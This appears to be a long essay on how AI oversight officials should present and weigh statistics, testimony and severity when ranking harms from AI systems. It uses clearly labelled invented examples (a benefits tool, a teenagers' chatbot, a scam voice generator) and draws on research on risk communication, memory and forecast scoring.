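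For an AI harm, good news is a figure lower than the official feared. If the same bias applies, an official may accept a vendor's low estimate more readily than an auditor's high one. Officials may also stop seeking evidence after bad news. Briscese and List (2024) found that overly optimistic policymakers adjusted their views when they saw the evidence, but then showed less demand for experiments.

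Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. When the results for cash transfers had wide confidence intervals, participants gave that program 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. Being wary of funding a program with uncertain benefits is reasonable, but an official who gives a harm less attention because estimates of its size vary widely could be ignoring a very large harm. When the estimates vary that much, it is usually right to pay for a better count.

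Giving the sample size may help officials judge precision. In an online follow-up, people could spend tokens on study results. Someone following the standard rule would have spent about 40 tokens on the most precise result and 5 on the least precise. People spent 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes instead. The improvement is small, but it takes staff no extra work to write "5,600 to 10,400, from a random check of 500 refusals".

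### One error rate in five formats

The invented benefits tool handles two million claims a year and refuses 100,000 of them, 8,000 wrongly. All the statements below are true.

| Format | Statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The tool wrongly refuses 0.4% of claimants | How often a refusal is wrong |
| Natural frequency | Of every 1,000 claimants, the tool refuses 50, including 4 wrongly | The total number of people harmed |
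| Count | The tool wrongly refuses 8,000 people a year | How many people use it |
| Comparison | The tool wrongly refuses 4 in every 1,000 claimants; caseworkers would wrongly refuse 3 | The total, and who the extra people are |
| Range | The tool wrongly refuses between 5,600 and 10,400 people a year | Whether that is better or worse than caseworkers |

The percentage is easy to misread because the same 8,000 people make up 0.4% of claimants and 8% of refusals. An official deciding whether someone should review each refusal needs the 8% figure, but a vendor will prefer the 0.4%.

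A natural frequency avoids the confusion by following one group of people through each step. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives an example from breast cancer screening. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. So do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. Only 80 of the 1,030 women with positive tests, or about 8%, therefore have cancer.

When 160 gynecologists received a problem like this as percentages, only 21% got it right. After training in how to translate the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did, according to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*. Some of that improvement may have come from the training rather than the format. But the same article cites a systematic review which found that both patients and health professionals understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. After a randomized trial of ways to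 describe the benefits of statins, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) also favored natural frequencies in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* recommends them for explaining the errors of rules that classify patients, much as a screening tool does.

Relative comparisons can mislead. The tool's error rate is 33% higher than the caseworkers', but that is only one more person in every 1,000. *Communicating study results to our patients* describes an operation for broken collarbones that made the bone 79% less likely to fail to heal, which meant one fewer failure for every nine patients who had the operation. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* recommends absolute risks over relative ones, and the People Lab's result on percentage changes gives officials a reason to insist on absolute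 figures. If staff show both rates, as the table does, anyone who wants the relative figure can work it out.

In an experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, people recognized that a number was less certain whether the text said so with a range or in words. But *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that saying a figure was uncertain, without saying how uncertain, reduced trust in it more than giving a range did. It advises against phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

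An official who has to rank harms needs statistics in more than one format. I would use a natural frequency to explain how the tool fails and a count, with its range, to show how much harm it does. I would add the comparison if the official is deciding whether to replace the tool.

### True statistics that mislead

A small percentage can describe a very large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The percentage alone sounds negligible, and saying that 99.85% of users showed no such signs would be just as true and even more reassuring. Staff should put the number of people next to any percentage of a large user base.

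Large counts can mislead too, including those that make a company look good. Suppose a chatbot company says that it referred 500,000 people to a crisis line last year. That is most of the users who needed a referral if there were 600,000 of them, but only a tenth if there were five million. Similarly, OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but we can't judge that count without knowing how many times it should have done so.

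Averages can hide a group that a system treats very badly. Suppose 100,000 of the benefits tool's claimants moved house during the year, and the tool often misreads a change of address.

| | Claimants | Wrongly refused by the tool | Wrongly refused by caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 300 (0.3%) |
| Did not move | 1,900,000 | 3,000 (0.16%) | 5,700 (0.3%) |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 8,000 (0.4%) | 6,000 (0.3%) |

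The tool is about twice as good as caseworkers for people who didn't move and nearly 17 times worse for people who did, but in the totals it looks only slightly worse. An official who saw only the totals might withdraw the tool or decide that the difference was too small to matter. It would be better to have caseworkers handle claims from people who had moved and leave the rest to the tool, which would cut wrongful refusals to 3,300.

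Staff have to look for such groups deliberately. In the random check of 500 refusals, about 25 of the 40 errors would involve people who had moved, so staff would probably notice the pattern. A group of 2,000 claimants might not appear in the sample, even if the tool wrongly refused a tenth of them. If a witness or caseworker suggests that a small group is at risk, staff should draw a separate sample from it.

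### A one-page table for comparing harms

The table below puts three AI harms side by side and, where possible, converts them to a common measure. All the figures are invented. The experiments tested some of these features separately, but not the whole layout, so staff should check that officials read it correctly before relying on it.

| | Benefits tool | Chatbot used by teenagers | Voice generator used in scams |
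|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed per year | 5,600 to 10,400 | Unknown | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| People exposed | 2 million claimants | 500,000 teenage users | 5 million pensioners |
| Harmed per 1,000 exposed | 2.8 to 5.2 | Unknown | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Typical harm | Ten weeks' income, delayed | Anything from lost sleep to suicide | Ten weeks' income, stolen |
| Total harm | 56,000 to 104,000 weeks' income | Unknown, and not measurable in income | 10,000 to 40,000 weeks' income |
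| Without the AI system | Caseworkers would wrongly refuse 6,000 people | Unknown | Some victims would have believed an ordinary scam call |
| Worst-affected group | People who moved: 50 per 1,000 | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |
| Source | Random check of 500 refusals | Company count of users in distress, with no comparison group | Low figure from bank records; high figure assumes one victim in four reports |
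| Most useful next check | Same check on caseworkers' decisions | Trial of a new safeguard on half of users | Survey of pensioners |

The source belongs on the same page as the number because officials tend to trust large effects however they were measured. For the voice generator, the people exposed are pensioners, not the fraudsters who use it.

Nine rows are probably not too many. In the People Lab's pilots, tables with fewer than 10 rows and tables with more than 20 led to similar choices. The Danish councillors had trouble with extra figures, but those figures all supported the same point, while each row here covers a different question.

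Staff should state that the common measure, weeks of income, treats a late payment as equal to a stolen one. An official who thinks theft is twice as bad can double the voice generator's total to between 20,000 and 80,000, which overlaps with the range for the benefits tool.

The ranking also depends on what the official is deciding. If the aim is to help people who have lost income, the benefits tool comes first on the original figures. For deciding which AI system to restrict, the relevant figure is the harm each one adds. After subtracting the caseworkers' 6,000 errors, the benefits tool's effect is between 400 fewer and 4,400 more wrongful refusals, or at most 44,000 extra weeks without income. The voice generator could add as many as 40,000 weeks, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

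The official can't yet place the chatbot in either ranking. It could be the least or the most harmful of the three systems, and the table doesn't contain enough information to tell. A trial of a new safeguard would at least show whether the company can prevent some of the harm, and the official could order one while investigating another system.

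## Combining the three kinds of evidence and testing the judgment

A committee can read a sound table, hear well-chosen witnesses and still vote with a mistaken view of the harm. Weeks usually pass between the hearing and the vote, and people forget numbers faster than stories. The committee therefore needs to see the numbers again when it decides, whatever order the evidence came in.

### What people remember a day later

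In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told people about three imaginary products, each with some positive and some negative reviews, and asked how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. With no other information, the best answer was 50%. For one product, participants learned a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they learned whether a single review was positive and read a story of six or seven sentences about it, such as Justin's account of stale sushi and a rude waiter. For the third, they learned nothing more. They answered immediately and again a day later, and accurate answers raised their chance of winning $30. The final sample had 985 people.

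| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift that the numbers alone would justify | 22.0 points | 18.7 points |
| Average shift a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost in a day | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

At first the statistics had the larger effect, as they should have, because they summarized several reviews and each story covered only one. A day later the stories had the larger effect. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the published version of the research, gives the same rates of decay.

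Most of the loss came from people forgetting the statistic altogether. Among those who remembered what kind of information they had seen and which way it pointed, beliefs hardly faded, whether they had seen a story or a statistic. A reminder might therefore restore most of a statistic's effect. However, the experiment didn't test reminders, and people with good memories may differ from the rest in other ways.

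Graeber and colleagues explain the forgetting as competition between similar memories. When people don't remember the exact fact, their model gives the chance of retrieving the right memory as

chance of recall = 1 / (1 + combined similarity of the competing memories)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 for each competitor. Suppose two other memories compete with the one an official needs. If each has a similarity of 0.8, as two error rates might, the chance of recall is 1/2.6, or 38%. If each has a similarity of 0.2, as two very different stories might, it is 1/1.4, or 71%.

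Further experiments fit this model. When people had to remember only one product, stories had almost no advantage over statistics. With six products, recall of statistics fell sharply while recall of stories stayed fairly stable. Stories were also harder to recall when they resembled one another. People recalled a review of a bar's interior 47% of the time when the other stories were about food and service, but 37% of the time when all three were about interiors. Naming the products Restaurant A, B and C instead of a restaurant, a bicycle and a video game made both stories and statistics harder to retrieve.

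Participants who saw a statistic or a bare verdict remembered it better if they had to imagine what a typical review would look like. Imagining one didn't change their immediate answers, but the next day 43% recalled the information correctly, compared with 33% of those who hadn't imagined anything. The wording of the later question may matter too. The 2024 version reports that people recall a story better when its content is more similar to the prompt, but this effect was weak at best in the 2022 draft.

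An oversight body's briefing papers should therefore call the systems "the benefits tool" and "the teenagers' chatbot" rather than System A and System B. If staff hide the names for a politically divisive comparison, they should restore them afterward. The agenda item for the vote can also repeat a detail from the table, such as "the tool that misreads changes of address", to bring the right evidence to mind.

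### From one day to several months

The experiment covers a single day, so it doesn't show whether a statistic loses another 73% of its effect each day after that. Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted writing the information down, but officials can take notes. They also excluded people whose beliefs moved the wrong way after they saw a statistic, which probably made the initial effect of statistics look somewhat larger.

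Real delays can be much longer. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act more than seven months after the parents testified. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that measured persuasion immediately and again one to 180 days later. Stories were slightly more persuasive than other messages at first (d = 0.14), and the advantage was about the same later (d = 0.16). If people always forgot numbers faster than stories, this advantage should have grown.

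There are two likely reasons it didn't. The comparison messages were materials such as brochures and lessons, which give reasons as well as figures. Each experiment also used a single message, so there was less to confuse it with, much as in the version with one product. An official following a dozen AI systems is closer to the version with six products.

The stories' advantage may even shrink with time. Oschatz and Marker estimate that it fell by 0.002 for each extra day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12, which is most of the average advantage. The estimate comes from only 14 experiments, nearly all about health, so the trend could easily be wrong.

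### Showing people a story and a number together

If people remember stories and forget numbers, an obvious solution is to present them together. *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support* reports three online experiments that tried this with 901 people in the UK. For unpopular policies, such as a meat tax and a 20 mph speed limit, participants read a statistic, an anecdote for or against the policy, or a combination. Before and after reading, they rated how effective they thought each policy would be and whether they supported it.

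Neither statistics nor anecdotes in favor of a policy made a significant difference, even together. Anecdotes against a policy lowered both ratings. Support fell by 5.1 to 7.3 points, according to BR-UK (2025), the British research program behind the study. After the first experiment, the team wrote in *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* that adding a favorable statistic softened the effect of a negative anecdote, but after all three experiments it called the results for that combination inconclusive.

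However, the anecdotes were quite different from testimony. In the anecdote against the speed limit, someone predicted that drivers would ignore it unless the police enforced it, which is a fairly good argument. The statistic was an unsupported claim that the policy could cut collisions by 40%, so participants may have had sensible reasons to give it less weight. Many also raised objections that neither kind of evidence addressed, such as fairness and personal choice.

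*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* is closer to the official's problem. Researchers asked people about vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches. Some saw summary statistics alongside an anecdote that added no information, and the anecdotes still affected people's decisions. Printing an error rate beside a claimant's story is worth doing, but it won't remove the story's influence.

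Other researchers recommend combining stories with statistics because the combination is persuasive. Allen, Bruflat and colleagues tested 15 messages on 1,270 people and found that a story with statistics persuaded people more than either alone, but they did not measure accuracy.

The meta-analyses have the same limitation, and their results depend on what the experiments measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had more influence on attitudes and intentions, with no clear difference for beliefs. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised perceived risk and intentions, and that the effect on perceived risk was especially strong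 for stories on video.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) offers a reason for the mixed results. Across 61 papers, anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, was unrelated to health or affected other people. A chatbot linked to suicides is a severe threat to health, so testimony is most likely to outweigh the figures in a case like that. A benefits tool that delays strangers' payments is closer to the cases where statistics are more persuasive.

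People who submit evidence seem to understand that words can persuade better than numbers. Musolff and colleagues describe research by Thaler and others in which experts were much more likely to use words instead of numbers when they wanted to persuade rather than inform. When someone submits a story without a figure, a committee could reasonably ask whether they have a figure.

### A sequence for one decision

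These findings suggest a way to organize a decision that takes several weeks.

1. Before reading the evidence, each official privately writes down how many people each system harms in a year. They also write down how many of the milder harms would be as bad as one of the more serious ones.
2. Staff hand out the one-page table of statistics, and the officials privately revise their estimates.
3. The officials hear witnesses or read scenarios, with the relevant rate printed beside each one. Staff record anything new that each account added.
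4. On the day of the decision, staff hand out the table again, with one line for each new fact from the witnesses and scenarios. Each official writes down final estimates and a ranking before anyone speaks.
5. Anyone whose estimates have changed since the second step writes down which fact changed them.

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. It combines findings from studies of how people judge product reviews, imaginary companies, medical treatments and public programs, and the steps could interfere with each other. For instance, an official who writes down a number in the first week might feel committed to it. Keeping the first estimates private, and not yet asking officials to justify them, should reduce the pressure to defend them.

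Officials see the table before they hear the witnesses so that they have a rate in mind when they consider an individual case. They see it again at the end because many will have forgotten the rate. They should also get back any calculator or side-by-side comparison, since federal officials valued programs no better once those aids were gone. In the third step, staff can ask officials to picture a typical wrongful refusal, which may help them remember the rate. Staff should base that example on a claimant drawn at random, not on the most severe case.

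Staff should present scenarios alongside a complete set of outcomes, because describing one outcome in detail tends to make it seem more likely. They should also avoid replaying video testimony just before the vote. In Musolff and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant stories shifted estimates by 5.2 points on video and 3.3 in writing. The part of that shift due to the story itself wasn't significantly larger on video, but officials can get the same fact from a written line with less risk.

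Asking officials whether a witness influenced them isn't enough. About a third of the effect of irrelevant stories came from people who said the stories hadn't influenced them. Others knew about the influence but couldn't fully correct for it. Comparing the dated estimates doesn't require officials to know what influenced them.

Requiring written reasons in the last step could lead officials to rely more on their existing attitudes, as the Danish politicians who had to justify an answer did. Officials should therefore write the number first and then name a fact, without arguing for a position. For example, staff can check the statement "The engineer told us that nobody had tested changes of address." A statement like "The testimony brought home how serious this is" may be sincere, but it gives no reason to change a count.

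### Weighing 8,000 refusals against ten grave injuries

Suppose an official has to choose between two invented systems. The benefits tool wrongly refuses 8,000 people a year. A chatbot with 5 million users gravely injures 10. The counts alone can't settle which harm is larger, because the injuries are much worse. The official has to decide how much one wrongful refusal counts compared with one grave injury. If that weight is w, the totals are

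benefits tool = 8,000 × w

chatbot = 10 × 1

| Refusals as bad as one grave injury | Weight of one refusal (w) | Benefits tool | Chatbot | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 80 | 10 | Benefits tool |
| 800 | 0.00125 | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 8 | 10 | Chatbot |

The ranking flips when one refusal is counted as 10/8,000, or 0.00125, as bad as a grave injury. Two officials who agree on every fact can still rank the systems differently if one thinks 100 refusals are as bad as a grave injury and the other thinks it takes 1,000. They should argue about that weighting, since another witness or a better table won't settle it.

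Each of the chatbot's 5 million users has a one in 500,000 chance of grave injury, while each of the tool's two million claimants has a one in 250 chance of a wrongful refusal. The number of users doesn't change the chatbot's current total, but these rates matter to someone deciding whether to use either system. They can also be used to estimate how the injuries might grow if the chatbot gained another 20 million users.

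Real counts would be less certain. If the tool wrongly refuses between 5,600 and 10,400 people, and the chatbot gravely injures between 5 and 20, the point at which the ranking flips could be between 280 and 2,080 refusals per injury. An official who thinks 100 refusals are as bad as one injury can put the benefits tool first without waiting for better data, and one who thinks it takes 5,000 can put the chatbot first. For an official whose figure falls between 280 and 2,080, a better count could change the answer, so it is worth collecting.

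Testimony can help an official decide how much weight to give a harm. Suppose an official thinks of a wrongful refusal as ten weeks' inconvenience and judges 2,000 of them to be as bad as one grave injury. The tool's total is then 4, well below the chatbot's 10. A claimant then testifies that she lost her home, which the official hadn't considered. The official decides that losing a home is a tenth as bad as a grave injury and keeps the old weight for everyone else.

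The new total depends on how many people lost their homes, and the witness doesn't know that. If it happened to 1% of the 8,000, the calculation is

80 × 0.1 + 7,920 × 0.0005 ≈ 12

and the benefits tool comes first. If it happened to 0.1%, the calculation is

8 × 0.1 + 7,992 × 0.0005 ≈ 4.8

and the chatbot does. Her testimony revealed a kind of harm that belonged in the calculation, and a survey of people the tool wrongly refused could supply the missing count.

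But testimony affects more than the severity weight. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, describes a study in which stories about vaccination made side effects seem more severe but less likely. Highly emotional stories had a greater effect on perceived risk, but more detailed stories did not. After hearing a witness, an official should therefore change the weight or add a new kind of harm, but leave the count alone unless the witness gave evidence about it.

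A higher severity weight isn't necessarily more accurate either. Staff can check it by interviewing the 40 people found in the random sample to have been wrongly refused. They should ask what these people lost and how long they took to recover, then ask the same questions about the injuries the chatbot caused. An official who hears only from claimants will learn a lot about the harm from wrongful refusals but may still have only a vague idea of the harm from the chatbot.

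Officials should write down their weights before anyone calculates the totals. Someone who already wants to investigate the chatbot, and knows that the ranking reverses at 800, can easily decide that a grave injury is as bad as 1,000 refusals. If an official changes a weight after seeing the totals, colleagues should ask why.

Investigating the smaller harm can sometimes do more good. Suppose an investigation would prevent half of the wrongful refusals but only one of the ten injuries. The comparison is then between 4,000 × w and 1, so the ranking changes at 4,000 refusals per injury instead of 800. An official who thinks that 1,000 refusals equal one injury would rank the chatbot as the larger harm but do more good by investigating the benefits tool.

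### Testing whether priorities follow size

To test whether judgments respond to the size of a harm, staff can randomly divide a large group of officials in two and give each half a memo about the benefits tool. The memos are identical except for the number of wrongful refusals a year, which is 800 in one and 8,000 in the other. Each official then says how many days of staff time the problem deserves. Using separate groups keeps officials from noticing that the test is about the number.

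Suppose the typical answer is 12 days for 800 refusals and 30 days for 8,000. The elasticity is

ln(30/12) / ln(8,000/800) ≈ 0.40

This is slightly better than the 0.33 among federal officials valuing public programs, but a harm ten times larger gets only 2.5 times the staff time. If the officials say beforehand that it should get about ten times as much, they fail by their own standard. Staff shouldn't set a maximum number of days, because a limit would keep the elasticity low.

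Adding a witness's testimony to half of the memos would make the test more useful. The four groups would see either a small or a large number, with or without the testimony. If the elasticity were 0.6 without the testimony and 0.2 with it, the testimony would be making officials less sensitive to the number. If the elasticity stayed at 0.6 while every answer rose, the testimony would have raised concern about the tool without reducing officials' sensitivity to the number.

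Because elasticity doesn't measure factual accuracy, officials also have to make predictions that someone can later check.

### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the accuracy of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Averaged over several questions, a perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

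In this invented example, an official answers three questions about last year's harms, both before and after hearing testimony. An independent check later establishes the correct answers.

| Question | Before | After | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the benefits tool wrongly refuse more than 6,000 people? | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Did the chatbot gravely injure more than 20? | 30% | 70% | No | 0.09 | 0.49 |
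| Did voice scams catch more than 2,000? | 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The testimony slightly improved the official's forecast about the benefits tool but made the chatbot forecast much worse. Overall, the official went from fairly accurate to little better than someone answering 50% every time.

The questions are about last year because the official can no longer affect those harms. If an official predicts that the tool will wrongly refuse more than 6,000 people next year and then gets it fixed, the forecast will be wrong for a good reason. The correct answers should come from random checks or surveys, not incident reports, since a well-publicized hearing can lead more people to report a harm. Asking about several thresholds, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 refusals, would show whether an official has the scale roughly right.

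Staff can't use the Brier score to test the severity weight, because no later count will show how many refusals are as bad as a grave injury. They can check only whether officials apply their weights consistently.

### Comparing vivid harms with diffuse ones

Staff can also test the officials' judgment against past decisions. They can list the harms that the body dealt with last year, total each kind using the officials' own weights, and compare the totals with the hours spent on each. The earlier example about incident counts had 40 pedestrians hit by delivery robots and 8,000 wrongful refusals. If the officials consider a collision a fiftieth as bad as a grave injury and a refusal a thousandth as bad, the refusals add up to ten times as much harm as the collisions.

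| | Total harm | Staff hours | Hours per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot collisions | 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 | 400 | 500 |
| Wrongful refusals | 8,000 × 0.001 = 8 | 200 | 25 |

Relative to the harm they caused, the collisions got 20 times as much attention. A legal duty to investigate every collision could justify this, as could a quick fix that prevented most of them. One comparison proves little, but if vivid harms get more time year after year and the officials can't explain why, they are probably setting priorities by vividness.

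An experiment can separate vividness from everything else that differs between two harms. Half the officials read a file with a witness's account of the benefits tool and a plain table about the chatbot. The other half read a witness's account of the chatbot and a plain table about the benefits tool. Both files give the same counts and descriptions of severity. If each group tends to rank the system with the witness's account first, the ranking depends on which system had that account.

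### Signs of failure, and what a small committee can learn

Some problems will show up without an experiment. One is a count that rises after a witness described only her own case. Another is that members can describe the witness on the day of the vote but can't recall the number harmed to within a factor of ten. It is also a bad sign if concern about every AI system rises by the same amount after a hearing about one. If members all write the same reason for changing their estimates, they may have discussed them first, in which case the estimates are no longer independent.

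It can also be a warning sign if nobody's estimates change after the officials receive the statistics. They may have known the figures already, or they may not have read them. Comparing their first estimates with the table will usually show which.

Experiments give much less precise results in a committee of ten. Suppose the members split into two groups of five for the test with 800 and 8,000 refusals, and individual answers typically vary by a factor of about 2.7. If the estimated elasticity were 0.40, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the committee couldn't tell whether its members ignored the number or gave it full weight. With 100 people in each group, the interval would be about 0.28 to 0.52. A small committee should run these experiments jointly with other bodies or on a larger group of staff, though staff may not judge as members do.

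Privacy is also harder to protect in a small group. A legislator may not want a record of judging 1,000 wrongful refusals to be as bad as one grave injury, especially if a journalist can obtain it. Staff could store the estimates under code numbers and publish only the range. But with ten members and strong party loyalties, colleagues may guess who wrote what, and members who expect exposure will write down what sounds best.

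Brier scores need less organization, because each member can keep a private record. But if ten members answer the same six questions each year, their 60 forecasts are tested against only six outcomes, and one surprising result can affect everyone's score. A committee that starts now may therefore need several years to find out whether its hearings are making members more accurate.
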